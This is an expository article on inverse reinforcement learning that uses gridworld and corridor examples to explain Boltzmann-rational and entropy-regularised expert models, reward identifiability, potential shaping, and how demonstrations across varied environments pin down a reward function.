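# Inferring reward functions from demonstrations when the environment varies across episodes

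## Inverse reinforcement learning and what can change between episodes

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each situation, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the inverse problem, the learner watches an expert, such as a driver or a helicopter pilot, and has to recover the reward function behind the expert's behaviour. Most methods learn from an expert who acts in one unchanging environment. There is less research on what a learner gains by watching the same expert in several environments, such as one where a wall has been moved and another where the floor is slippery.

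### A small world to reason about

A gridworld is a board of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. Researchers like such boards because they can compute the best behaviour exactly. This one has eleven open squares:

```
g  .  .  S  L  L  G
#  #  #  .  .  .  .
```

The expert, the person or program whose behaviour the learner watches, starts at S and can move up, down, left or right. The # squares are walls, and a move into a wall or off the board leaves the expert where it was. L is lava, g is a small goal and G is a large goal. The reward is 5 for reaching g, 10 for reaching G, −10 for each step spent in lava and 0 for plain floor. An episode, one run of the task, ends when the expert reaches either goal.

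A Markov decision process describes such a task mathematically. It consists of a set of states (the open squares), a set of actions (the four moves), a starting state, a reward function R, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the dynamics P(s′ | s, a), which give the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The environment consists of all these components except R.

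The discount factor γ multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the small goal, three moves to the left, is worth 5 × 0.9³ = 3.65 from the start. The large goal is also three moves away, but two of those moves end in lava, which brings the total for that route to −9.81. The detour through the lower row takes five moves and is worth 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90, which makes it the best route.

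A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random: π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The value V^π(s) is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from s onwards if it follows π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a and follows π only afterwards. For the best possible policy, people write V⋆ and Q⋆, and the two satisfy

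Q⋆(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V⋆(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states and V⋆(s′) is the largest action value at s′. At S, going down has an action value of 5.90. Going left has 4.78, which may look too high, since the small goal is worth only 3.65. But Q⋆ assumes perfect play after the first move, and after a step to the left the perfect thing to do is to turn round and head for the large goal, two moves late.

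### From behaviour back to reward

Russell (1998) posed the inverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The learner has a decision process without its reward, along with optimal behaviour in that process, and must find the reward. Ng and Russell described the whole set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. The set is large and includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it.

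Inferring an expert's reward function can help a learner act in situations the demonstrations don't cover, where copying the expert may fail. Copying, or behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning to train a policy directly on the expert's recorded states and actions. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a robot that should cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at junctions the expert never visited. If the robot instead infers that the expert prefers fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a route anywhere.

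The same thing happens on the small board if somebody walls up the third open square of the lower row. A cloned policy goes down, moves right once and then pushes against the new wall forever. A learner with the right reward replans and settles for g. Even a slight change in the dynamics can make a policy useless while the reward stays as good as it was, an argument that Arora and Doshi (2018) trace to Russell in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

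Inverse reinforcement learning needs a theory of how the expert's wants turn into actions, and copying has the advantage of not needing one. How much that matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward that misses the expert's real motives is acceptable if the goal is only to imitate and the imitation comes out well, but not if the goal is to learn what the person wants.

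### Two models of an imperfect expert

Ng and Russell assume that the expert acts optimally. Real experts make mistakes, and if the learner assumes perfection, one careless step can rule out every sensible reward. Most later work therefore assumes that the expert is only roughly optimal, and two definitions of "roughly optimal" are the most common.

The Boltzmann-rational expert picks better actions more often, according to

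π(a | s) = exp(β Q⋆(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q⋆(s, b)),

with the sum over all actions b. The number β sets how reliable the expert is. At β = 0 the expert chooses blindly, and as β goes to infinity the expert becomes optimal. For the first move on the small board, the formula gives these probabilities:

| First move from S | Q⋆ | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down, towards the detour | 5.90 | 53% | 95% |
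| Up, into the edge of the board | 5.31 | 29% | 5% |
| Left, towards g | 4.78 | 17% | 0.3% |
| Right, into the lava | −3.10 | under 0.01% | practically 0 |

The model is convenient, but people may not behave this way. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024), which applies the same idea to whole paths instead of single actions, describes the mismatch with actual human behaviour as a bottleneck for robots that work with people.

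The entropy-regularised expert maximises a different quantity, the expected sum of γ^t (R(s_t) + α H(π(s_t))). Here H is the entropy of the expert's choice in the current state, a measure of randomness that is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. So the expert earns a bonus for not committing itself, and α sets the size of the bonus. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the resulting behaviour for α = 1. For general α it takes the form

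Q^soft(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^soft(s′),

V^soft(s) = α log Σ exp(Q^soft(s, a) / α),

and the expert takes action a with probability proportional to exp(Q^soft(s, a) / α). The only change from the ordinary equations is that a "soft" maximum, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, replaces the plain maximum over actions.

The two policies have similar formulas, so the difference between them is easy to miss. A Boltzmann-rational expert rates each action as if it would act perfectly from the next step on, even though it won't. An entropy-regularised expert takes its own later randomness into account. For example, an expert might choose between two doors, with no discounting and α = β = 1. Behind the first door, one of four moves brings 10 and the other three end in lava at −10. Behind the second, all four moves bring 9. The Boltzmann-rational expert compares 10 with 9 and takes the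 first door 73% of the time. For the entropy-regularised expert, the first door is still worth about 10, but the second is worth 9 + log 4, or 10.39, because the expert can choose randomly among its four moves without losing reward. It therefore takes the second door 60% of the time.

The entropy-regularised expert can thus prefer an action that is worse on reward alone, as *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also notes. Skalse and Abate defend this as a description of limited rationality, with the example of a traveller who chooses a direct train over a slightly faster route with tight connections.

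The entropy-regularised model simplifies when each action has only one possible outcome. With α = 1, the probability of a path is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Gleave and Toyer show that in noisy environments this formula, multiplied by the transition probabilities, describes an expert who counts on being lucky. Such an expert takes a risky shortcut over a safe path because the shortcut earns a high reward if it succeeds. A learner who watches the expert in environments with different amounts of noise therefore needs the full recursion.

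Bayesian methods typically assume a Boltzmann-rational expert, while most theorems about when the reward can be identified from behaviour assume an entropy-regularised one. Results from one therefore do not automatically apply to the other.

### What can differ from one episode to the next

The mildest change is a new starting state. It doesn't change the best action in any square, only which parts of the expert's policy the demonstration shows. For example, an optimal expert who starts right beside g walks seven moves to G instead, because from there G is worth 10 × 0.9⁷ = 4.78 and g is worth 4.50.

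Changes to the dynamics can alter which behaviour is best. Walls can do this, as the blocked corridor showed, and so can noise in movement. If half of all moves slip sideways, a quarter to each side, an agent walking along the lower row risks slipping into the lava, so the small goal is the better aim from S. In simulated robots, changing physical quantities such as gravity, friction or the mass of a limb has a similar effect, because they determine how the robot moves when a joint is pushed. Such changes can be easy to make. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) mentions moving objects and adding obstacles, and counts a different car or time of day as a different environment for a driver.

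The discount factor can also vary. On the small board, the detour to G is worth more than the walk to g only if 10γ⁵ > 5γ³, which requires γ to be above about 0.71. An expert with the same reward function but a γ below that threshold goes left.

All these cases keep the expert and its reward fixed. Suppose we see an expert head for G on Monday and for g on Tuesday. Someone may have walled up the corridor overnight, the expert may have wanted something else on Tuesday, or Tuesday's expert may have been a different and clumsier person. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, address the last two possibilities, one expert with several tasks and several experts at one task. Their first model gives every demonstration its own reward function and reliability parameter, linked only through a shared prior, meaning a common assumption about which values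 are likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish both problems from their own, in which the dynamics change and the reward does not.

If only the wall changed, both days provide evidence about the same unknown rewards, so the learner can keep only the reward functions that explain the expert's behavior on both days. If the expert's wants changed, Tuesday's behavior provides little evidence about what G was worth on Monday.

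### Rewards on places and rewards on kinds of object

Objects can also move between episodes, and this is where the learner's way of writing down the reward starts to matter. It could keep a table with one number for each of the eleven squares. Or it could attach the numbers to kinds of object: one each for floor, lava, small goal and large goal. In the second case the reward is a weighted sum of features,

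R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … ,

where each feature φ is 1 if the square holds that kind of object and 0 otherwise, and the learner looks for the weights w. Features can be richer than this. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known system that learned a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 of them.

As long as nothing moves, the two descriptions are interchangeable. Now shift the lava down one row:

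```
g  .  .  S  .  .  G
#  #  #  .  L  L  .
```

The best route is now the straight one, worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. A learner with the correct reward table for the old board still avoids the two squares in the upper row, which are now harmless. It takes the old detour, crosses both lava squares and gets a return of −9.49. A learner that has learned that lava has a reward of −10, and can see where the lava is, goes straight to G. The expert's reward *as a function of squares* has changed between the two boards, so a learner with a table is no longer observing one reward in two environments. The reward is the same on both boards if states are described by what they contain.

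A reward table, which assigns a number to each location, works when the objects stay in place. In the maze example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, the walls change but the goals and the lava do not move, so the same table still applies. A table can also express preferences that no chosen feature captures, such as a liking for one particular corner, whereas a feature-based reward is limited to the features someone chose. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, by Levine, Popović and Koltun, presents a method that estimates how relevant each feature is and lets the reward depend on the features nonlinearly. This makes choosing features somewhat easier, but the designer still has to supply them.

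When the dynamics vary, a reward that depends on where the agent lands must also include the landing state in its description. Skalse and Abate show that one can always average a reward for complete transitions, R(s, a, s′), into a reward for states and actions, R(s, a), without changing the value of any policy, but only for one particular set of dynamics. For example, if stepping into lava gives a reward of −10 and the lava is just to the right of state S, then going right from S has a reward of −10. If a wall separates S from the lava in another episode, the same action has a reward of 0.

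### Scoring a learned reward

In experiments, researchers usually know the true reward because they wrote it, so they can check the learner's answer against it. The obvious score is the reward error, the distance between the two lists of numbers, but it can be badly misleading. Doubling every reward on the original board gives a Euclidean distance of 18 from the truth without changing the best behaviour. If only the large goal's reward is wrong, at 6 instead of 10, the distance is just 4, but a planner using that reward now goes to g.

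Counting the states in which the learned policy disagrees with the expert's is no better, as Arora and Doshi observe, since a single disagreement can be the one that ruins the task. They recommend comparing values under the true reward. The usual measure of this kind is regret,

regret = V⋆ − V^π,

where π is the policy that the learner plans with its learned reward, and both values use the true reward and the dynamics of the test environment. In the example with the lowered goal, the regret is 5.90 − 3.65, or about 2.26 before rounding. In the example with the shifted lava it is 16.8, although the table had no error at all on the board where it came from. That is why the tests that matter most for transfer, the use of a learned reward in new environments, measure regret in environments that the learner has not seen.

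Regret depends on how a paper accounts for different starting states. Kleine Buening and colleagues average over the starting distribution, whereas Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use the worst state in one place and the sum over all states in another. An average can hide very poor performance from a rare starting state. Regret also depends on whether a paper compares the learner with the best policy or with the expert, because a learner that has correctly inferred an error-prone expert's reward may outperform the expert.

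Some researchers have tried to improve how the error in a learned reward is measured, using distances between reward functions. Skalse and Abate review two such distances, EPIC and DARD, and propose a family of distances called STARC. A small STARC distance guarantees low worst-case regret, and a large one guarantees high worst-case regret. These guarantees hold for one set of dynamics at a time, so a small distance in the training environment does not guarantee low regret in an environment with different dynamics.

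## What demonstrations in a single environment leave undetermined

A corridor of six cells shows how little demonstrations in one environment can reveal about the reward function. The expert steps left or right, and the episode ends when it reaches either end. The left end gives a reward of 1, the right end gives an unknown reward x, and the four cells in between give none. The expert acts optimally with discount factor γ = 0.9, where a reward at step t is multiplied by γ^(t−1).

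If the cells are numbered 1 to 6 from the left and the expert starts in cell 3, the left end is two steps away and the right end is three. The left end is then worth 0.9 and the right end 0.81x. The expert goes left, so x must be below 1.11, but it could be 1.1, 0 or −100. A thousand more demonstrations from cell 3 would not narrow this range, because an optimal expert takes the same two steps every time.

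Now the expert starts in cell 4, three steps from the left end and two from the right. From there, the left end is worth 0.81 and the right end 0.9x. This time the expert goes right, so x must be above 0.9. The starting state is part of the environment, so the learner has now seen two environments, and the second narrows x to between 0.9 and 1.11.

In this example, the learner was given the reward at the left end and the zero rewards in the middle cells, so it had to infer only one reward. Usually it has to infer a reward for every state, or for every state-action pair.

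### The rewards that fit a policy

Ng and Russell found the exact condition for a reward to fit a policy when the reward depends only on the state. Let R be the list of rewards, P_a the table of transition probabilities under action a, with one row for each current state, and P_π the same table when the expert follows its policy π. Then π is optimal exactly when, for every action a and in every state,

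(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

The inverse (I − γP_π)⁻¹ in the formula equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, which adds up the discounted visits to each state. Multiplying it by R gives V^π, the value of every state under the expert's policy. The first bracket compares the expected value of the next state under the expert's action with the expected value under action a. So the condition holds if no single change of action leads to a higher expected value for the next state. The current state's reward drops out because the expert receives it whichever action it takes.

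Suppose the expert's policy in the corridor is to go left from cells 2 and 3 and right from cells 4 and 5. The inequality for cell 3 compares V(2) = 0.9 with V(4) = 0.81x, and the one for cell 4 compares V(5) = 0.9x with V(3) = 0.81. These give the same two bounds as before. A learner who sees the whole policy gets both bounds, but a single walk from cell 3 shows only what the expert does in cells 3 and 2. Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish these two kinds of evidence in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Given only a walk, a reward fits if at least one of its optimal policies agrees with the walk in the cells the expert visited.

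Each inequality is linear in R, so it divides the space of possible rewards along a flat boundary and rules out one side. With n states and k actions, there are n(k − 1) inequalities. If the rewards also have upper and lower limits, the remaining set is a convex polytope, so any weighted average of two rewards in the set is also in the set. Another environment adds more inequalities, and the learner keeps only the rewards that satisfy all of them.

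### Differences that no environment can reveal

Some ambiguity remains however many environments the learner tries. Amin and Singh call it *representational*. For example, a reward that is zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities. An expert with this reward is indifferent and may do anything, including exactly what an expert with goals would do. An algorithm that always recognised indifference would therefore misjudge some experts who do have goals, so Amin and Singh require a correct answer only when the true reward is not constant.

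One way to exclude indifference is to assume more about the expert. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) assume that an optimal expert takes every optimal action some of the time. Under this assumption, if the expert never goes right from cell 3, going right must be suboptimal there. They admit that the assumption may be demanding.

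The shift and scale of a reward function are also representational. Adding the same constant to every state's reward gives the expert an extra amount that it can't influence, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number only changes their units. Amin and Singh remove both ambiguities by subtracting the smallest reward and dividing by the range, which turns the rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 into 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1. They prove that two state-based reward functions lead to the same optimal policies in all environments exactly when this procedure gives the same result for both.

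Both invariances have limits. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if the expert keeps collecting it after the episode ends. Otherwise, in the corridor, adding 1 to the reward of every step makes the left end worth 2.8 from cell 3, while pacing up and down forever is worth 10, so the expert would never finish. The scale of the rewards can't be inferred from an optimal expert, but it can be inferred from a Boltzmann-rational expert with a known β, because that expert makes fewer mistakes when all its rewards double. If β is unknown, the scale is ambiguous again, because doubling the rewards and halving β leaves the expert's behavior unchanged.

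### Differences that another environment can reveal

Amin and Singh call the rest of the ambiguity *experimental*. Two rewards can imply the same behaviour in the observed environment and different behaviour elsewhere, as x = 0 and x = 1 do in the corridor. In Amin and Singh's example, an expert in a maze always takes a shortest path to one square. The expert may want only that square, or it may also want a second square that lies on a shortest path to the first. One rearrangement of the walls reveals that the second square is rewarding. In another, the expert goes to the second square when it is at most 4 steps away and the first is at least 11, which gives the learner some idea of the squares' relative worth.

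States that the expert never enters are the most common source of experimental ambiguity. On the small board with the lava, the optimal expert takes the lower row to G. If the learner knows every reward except that of the lava, it can infer from the detour only that the penalty for a step in lava is at least 0.81, since any smaller penalty would make the straight route better. The true penalty was 10. If only the small goal's reward is unknown, it could be anything up to 8.1, including a negative value.

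The expert's behaviour mostly sets upper limits on the rewards in states it avoids. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that rewards in states an optimal expert never visits can vary almost freely, as long as going there doesn't become worthwhile. A learner could even assign a large reward to such a state if it also assigned a large enough penalty to getting there.

Amin and Singh measured how far a reward function inferred from a single environment can be from the true one, using mazes on a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The learner saw the expert's complete policy on one maze and chose a reward function by Ng and Russell's selection rule. Even with the best of 100 random mazes and the best setting of the rule, the largest error in any square was above 5. The learner had therefore either missed more than half the value of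 the best square or assigned a large reward to a square worth 1 or nothing. This is error in the reward values, not regret, but the purpose of the experiment was to recover those values.

### Potential shaping

Another ambiguity affects states that the expert does visit. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, with Φ = 0 where an episode ends. Potential shaping replaces the reward for going from s to s′ by

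R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For example, let Φ be 1 in cell 4 of the corridor and 0 elsewhere. Every step into cell 4 then adds 0.9 to the reward, and every step out subtracts 1. An expert who enters must leave one step later, and discounting multiplies that loss by 0.9, so it exactly cancels the gain. An expert who starts in cell 4 loses 1 whichever way it goes. In general, the potentials along a path cancel in pairs, so every path from s loses the same amount, Φ(s), and the best path stays the same.

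Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that, apart from multiplying by a positive number, it is the only change to the reward guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the environment. If episodes never end, adding a constant to every reward is a special case, because giving every state the potential k adds (γ − 1)k to every reward.

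Whether the ambiguity from shaping is representational or experimental depends on which variables the reward is a function of. If it is a function of complete transitions (s, a, s′), changing the dynamics cannot reveal shaping as long as γ stays the same. Amin and Singh define rewards on states alone, which generally cannot express a bonus for entering cell 4 and a penalty for leaving it, and only shift and scale remain undetermined over all environments. Rewards on states and actions fall in between, because a shaping term averaged over next states is undetectable only under the dynamics used to average it.

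Skalse and colleagues identified all the changes to a reward function that leave an expert's behaviour in a single environment the same. For a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised expert, the two kinds of change are potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. S′-redistribution is only possible if the reward can depend on the next state. An optimal expert's behaviour is compatible with more changes, because it shows only which action is best and not by how much.

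In the corridor, the expert's mistakes provide a lot of information about x. A Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 10 goes left from cell 3 about 85% of the time if x is 0.9, 71% if x is 1 and 52% if x is 1.1. An optimal expert goes left every time in all three cases, so its choices there don't distinguish between these values.

### One free number per state

Even an expert who makes such informative mistakes leaves a lot open when the learner has to find every reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly how much for the entropy-regularised expert. They write λ for the weight of the entropy bonus, f for the reward and T for the transition probabilities. Their Theorem 1 concerns a learner who knows the environment, λ and the expert's policy π perfectly, where π gives every action some probability. Take any function v that assigns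 a number to each state. Then exactly one reward produces the policy π and has v as its value function:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s).

This expert chooses actions with probability π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ), so Q(s, a) = V(s) + λ log π(a | s). Q(s, a) also equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Setting these two expressions equal and solving for the reward gives the formula, with V in place of v.

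The surprising part is that any v will do. To prove it, Cao and colleagues put the reward f back into the expert's planning problem and look at the gap g between the resulting value function and v, divided by λ. The gap satisfies

exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a | s) exp(γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) g(s′)).

The right-hand side is an average of γg over the next states. Where g is largest, it is therefore at most γ times itself, and since γ is below 1, it can't be positive there. By the same reasoning, g can't be negative where it is smallest. So g is zero everywhere, and v is the true value function for the reward f.

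Counting gives the same result. A reward for n states and k actions consists of nk numbers. The policy gives k − 1 independent numbers per state, because its probabilities must add up to 1, so nk − n(k − 1) = n numbers remain free, one per state. In the corridor, the expert chooses between two moves in each of four cells, so the reward has eight numbers, the policy gives four, and four remain free. More demonstrations would only improve the estimate of the policy, which the theorem already assumes is known. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions, where the reward is also free for anything the expert does with probability zero.

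If v = 0 everywhere, the reward is λ log π(a | s). For an expert who goes left 80% of the time from cell 3, with λ = 1, this gives −0.22 for a step left and −1.61 for a step right. The learner would conclude that the expert dislikes stepping right for its own sake and doesn't care where the corridor leads. This reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly but only restates it, so if someone swapped the two ends, the learner would still expect the expert to go left. Cao and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as separating immediate rewards from future ones.

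The same problem arises in economics, in dynamic discrete choice models. In these models, a person adds a random private shock to the value of each option and picks the highest, and the economist sees only the choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that with suitable shocks this person behaves exactly like the entropy-regularised expert. The economist therefore cannot tell from states and actions, however much data there is, whether the variation in someone's choices came from shocks or from a taste for randomness.

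### When the reward depends only on the state

The count of n free numbers applies when every action in every state can have its own reward. If the reward depends only on the state, it has n unknowns, and the policy often provides more than enough equations. Cao and colleagues show that one environment can then be enough to determine the reward of an entropy-regularised expert up to a constant.

Two states are linked if the expert can move to either one from the same state, which may be one of the two. When moves are deterministic, the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. On a ring of six numbered cells where every move leads to a neighbour, no chain connects the even cells to the odd ones, because the expert always chooses between two even cells or two odd cells. Adding 0.9 to the reward of every even cell and subtracting 1 from that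 of every odd cell therefore leaves the behaviour unchanged when γ = 0.9. Letting the expert stay still in just one cell links the two groups and removes the ambiguity.

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state brings a real gain, and the data can sometimes show the assumption to be wrong, because most conceivable policies in such an environment cannot be explained by any state-only reward. But an expert may well care how it reaches a state, for example how much fuel a move uses, and a learner restricted to state-only rewards then cannot recover the expert's true reward.

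### Picking one reward anyway

An algorithm usually has to return a single reward, so it needs a rule for choosing among those that fit. Ng and Russell's rule, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, prefers rewards that make the expert's action much better than the next best one, and subtracts a penalty for large rewards so that most states end up at zero. Suppose the true reward at the right end of the corridor is 0.5. The expert then goes left from all four cells, and any x up to 0.729 fits this behaviour. Raising x only narrows the expert's margin in cell 5, so the rule never raises it above zero. It sets x to zero if the penalty is heavy and to the lowest value allowed if the penalty is light. The rule therefore treats a modest goal as either worthless or a hazard, though nothing in the behaviour supports either conclusion.

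Recent methods have better-founded rules for choosing a reward, but the same limitation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) can penalise rewards that make undemonstrated actions look optimal, and then selects a reward that separates the demonstrators from a policy known or assumed to be much worse. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects by least squares, which gives the estimate a well-defined target. Economists often fix the reward of one action in each state, such as doing nothing, following a 2002 result by Magnac and Thesmar that Kang describes. This supplies n numbers, one for each state, which is exactly as many as the demonstrations leave undetermined. The other rewards follow if the economist knows the fixed ones, but if those are set to zero by convention, the resulting reward function is also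 only a convention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) also selects its reward by such a normalisation, and cautions that if the model of the expert is wrong, the result need not be the agent's actual reward.

### Harmless for imitation, harmful for transfer

Little of this ambiguity matters to a learner that only needs to imitate the expert in the same environment. If an optimal expert takes every optimal action some of the time, all the rewards that fit its complete policy have the same optimal policies in that environment. Without that assumption, the all-zero reward also fits, and a planner using it could choose any policy. For Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised experts, Skalse and Abate prove the stronger result that every reward that fits ranks all policies in the same order.

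The stronger guarantee helps when the planner is imperfect. An optimal expert would walk left from cell 3 whether x is 1.1 or −100, and so would a planner that always finds the best route. A planner that sometimes goes right by mistake loses almost nothing if x is 1.1 but a great deal if x is −100, and the learned reward may not show how large that loss would be.

A learned reward can fail when the environment changes. Suppose the learner has settled on a reward for states and actions that includes the shaping term for cell 4, so that moving right from cell 3 earns 0.9. This is harmless in the original corridor, because the next step cancels the bonus. But if a wall is added between cells 3 and 4, moving right from cell 3 leaves the agent where it is and still earns 0.9 under the learned reward. The agent never reaches cell 4, so it never incurs the penalty for leaving it. A planner using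 this reward pushes against the wall forever, for a total learned reward of 9, when it could walk left and collect a true reward of 0.9.

A change in the discount factor causes a similar failure. If the potential of cell 4 is 10, the reward is 9 for stepping into the cell and −10 for stepping out. At γ = 0.9, these cancel over a round trip from cell 3, since 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. At γ = 0.8, the same trip has a discounted return of 9 − 0.8 × 10 = 1, so the planner moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4 instead of going to either end.

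Skalse and Abate prove that if the dynamics differ at all, even in one state, two rewards that fit the old behaviour can lie as far apart in the new environment as the STARC distance allows. Suppose an action leads to A 99% of the time and to B otherwise. Adding 100 to the reward for landing in A and subtracting 9,900 from the reward for landing in B leaves the action's average reward unchanged, so no behaviour in that environment can reveal the difference. If the chance of B rises to 2%, the same changes to the reward lower the action's average by 100.

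This result concerns the worst reward that fits the demonstrations, and it depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. A learner that prefers small or simple rewards would be unlikely to choose −9,900, but it would be relying on that preference to rule out a value that the demonstrations allow. Cao and colleagues compare this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that a change of policy alters the decision rules on which economists base their forecasts. To predict what people will do under a new policy, a forecaster has to know what they want, and a reward that only reproduces their behaviour under the old policy is not enough.

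## When demonstrations from several environments determine the reward

In a single environment, an entropy-regularised expert's policy determines the reward only up to one free number per state, because any function of the state can serve as the expert's value function. A second environment narrows the possible rewards because the same reward must also fit the expert's policy there. Cao and colleagues prove that the expert's policies in two environments can be enough to determine the reward of every action in every state up to a constant, if the environments differ in the right way.

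### Two expressions for the same reward

Suppose the expert follows policy π₁ in an environment with transition probabilities T₁ and discount factor γ₁, and π₂ in one with T₂ and γ₂. The reward and the weight λ of the entropy bonus are the same in both. Each environment then gives an expression for the reward in terms of its own unknown value function, v₁ or v₂. Since both expressions describe the same reward, they must be equal for every state s and action a:

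λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′).

The learner knows everything in this equation except v₁ and v₂. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |A| × |S| linear equations for 2|S| unknown values. Once the learner has solved for these values, either side of the equation gives the reward.

One ambiguity always survives. Adding c to every reward raises v₁ by c/(1 − γ₁) and v₂ by c/(1 − γ₂) everywhere, and neither policy changes. Cao and colleagues call two environments *value-distinguishing* if no other ambiguity survives. Formally, whenever two functions w and w̃ satisfy

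w(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

for every state and action, at least one of them must be constant. A solution that isn't constant could be added to v₁ and v₂ without disturbing any equation, and it would change the reward in a way that neither policy reveals.

In this form the condition is hard to check, and Cao and colleagues did not check it in their own experiments. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. For each action a, let T₁(a) be the table of transition probabilities in the first environment, with one row per current state, and let I be the identity matrix. Stack the blocks for all k actions:

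```
I − γ₁T₁(a₁)     I − γ₂T₂(a₁)
I − γ₁T₁(a₂)     I − γ₂T₂(a₂)
     ...              ...
I − γ₁T₁(aₖ)     I − γ₂T₂(aₖ)
```

The rank of this matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which no column is a linear combination of the others. It equals the number of independent constraints the equations place on the 2|S| unknowns. Rolland and colleagues prove that the two policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2|S| − 1, and that this condition is equivalent to the one given by Cao and colleagues. The matrix contains no demonstrations, so a researcher can run the test before collecting any. For three environments there are three value functions, and the required rank is 3|S| − 1.

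There are usually more equations than the rank requires, and the extra ones provide a partial check on the assumptions. If no pair of value functions satisfies all the equations, no single reward explains both policies.

### Two states and two buttons

The smallest interesting case has two states, A and B, and two buttons, "stay" and "switch". Both discount factors are 0.9. In the first environment the buttons always work, and in the second "switch" fails half the time and leaves the expert where it was. The stacked matrix is then:

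```
              v₁(A)   v₁(B)   v₂(A)   v₂(B)
stay in A      0.1     0       0.1     0
stay in B      0       0.1     0       0.1
switch in A    1      −0.9     0.55   −0.45
switch in B   −0.9     1      −0.45    0.55
```

The two "stay" rows have the same sum as the two "switch" rows, so one row is redundant. The other three are independent, so the rank is 3, or 2|S| − 1. If the second environment is identical to the first, the last two columns repeat the first two, and the rank is 2. The reward then has a free parameter besides the constant, however long the learner watches the expert.

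Suppose, for example, that λ = 1 and the expert gets a reward of 1 for each step it begins in B and 0 for each step it begins in A. In the first environment, it presses "switch" in A 71.1% of the time. In the second, where the button is less reliable, it does so 69.4% of the time. In each environment, it presses "stay" in B as often as it presses "switch" in A.

The learner sees only these percentages. Its equation for "stay" in A is

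log 0.289 + 0.1 v₁(A) = log 0.306 + 0.1 v₂(A),

so v₂(A) is about 0.57 below v₁(A). The equation for "stay" in B puts v₂(B) about 0.24 above v₁(B). Putting both into the equation for "switch" in A leaves one unknown, the difference v₁(B) − v₁(A), and the answer is 1. From there the learner finds that both buttons in A have the same reward and that both buttons in B have a reward higher by 1, which is correct.

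With the first environment alone, the learner could instead have set v₁ to zero and concluded that the expert simply likes pressing "switch" in A and "stay" in B. An expert with that reward would press "switch" in A 71.1% of the time in every environment, so the drop to 69.4% rules out that reward.

### What Rolland and colleagues tested

Randomly generated environments pass the test easily. Rolland and colleagues drew 100 problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and in every one the rank was 35, the highest possible. This explains why Cao and colleagues had already been able to recover rewards in problems of this size.

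The second test used a gridworld with 100 squares, where each move had probability α of going to a random neighbouring square instead of the intended one. Demonstrations from one expert at α = 0.4 and another at α = 0.2 together determined the reward up to a constant, so changing how reliably moves succeed can be enough, even when the walls and discount factor stay the same.

Demonstrations from two experts can also determine the reward if the experts act under the same dynamics but have different known discount factors. The requirement is then simpler, because only the matrix formed by stacking the differences between the first action's transition table and each other action's must have rank |S| − 1. The two-button world and the gridworld meet this condition. The ring of six cells does not, because neither expert's choices would reveal a bonus on all the even cells. Rolland and colleagues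 note that a single expert reveals a reward that depends only on the state under the same condition.
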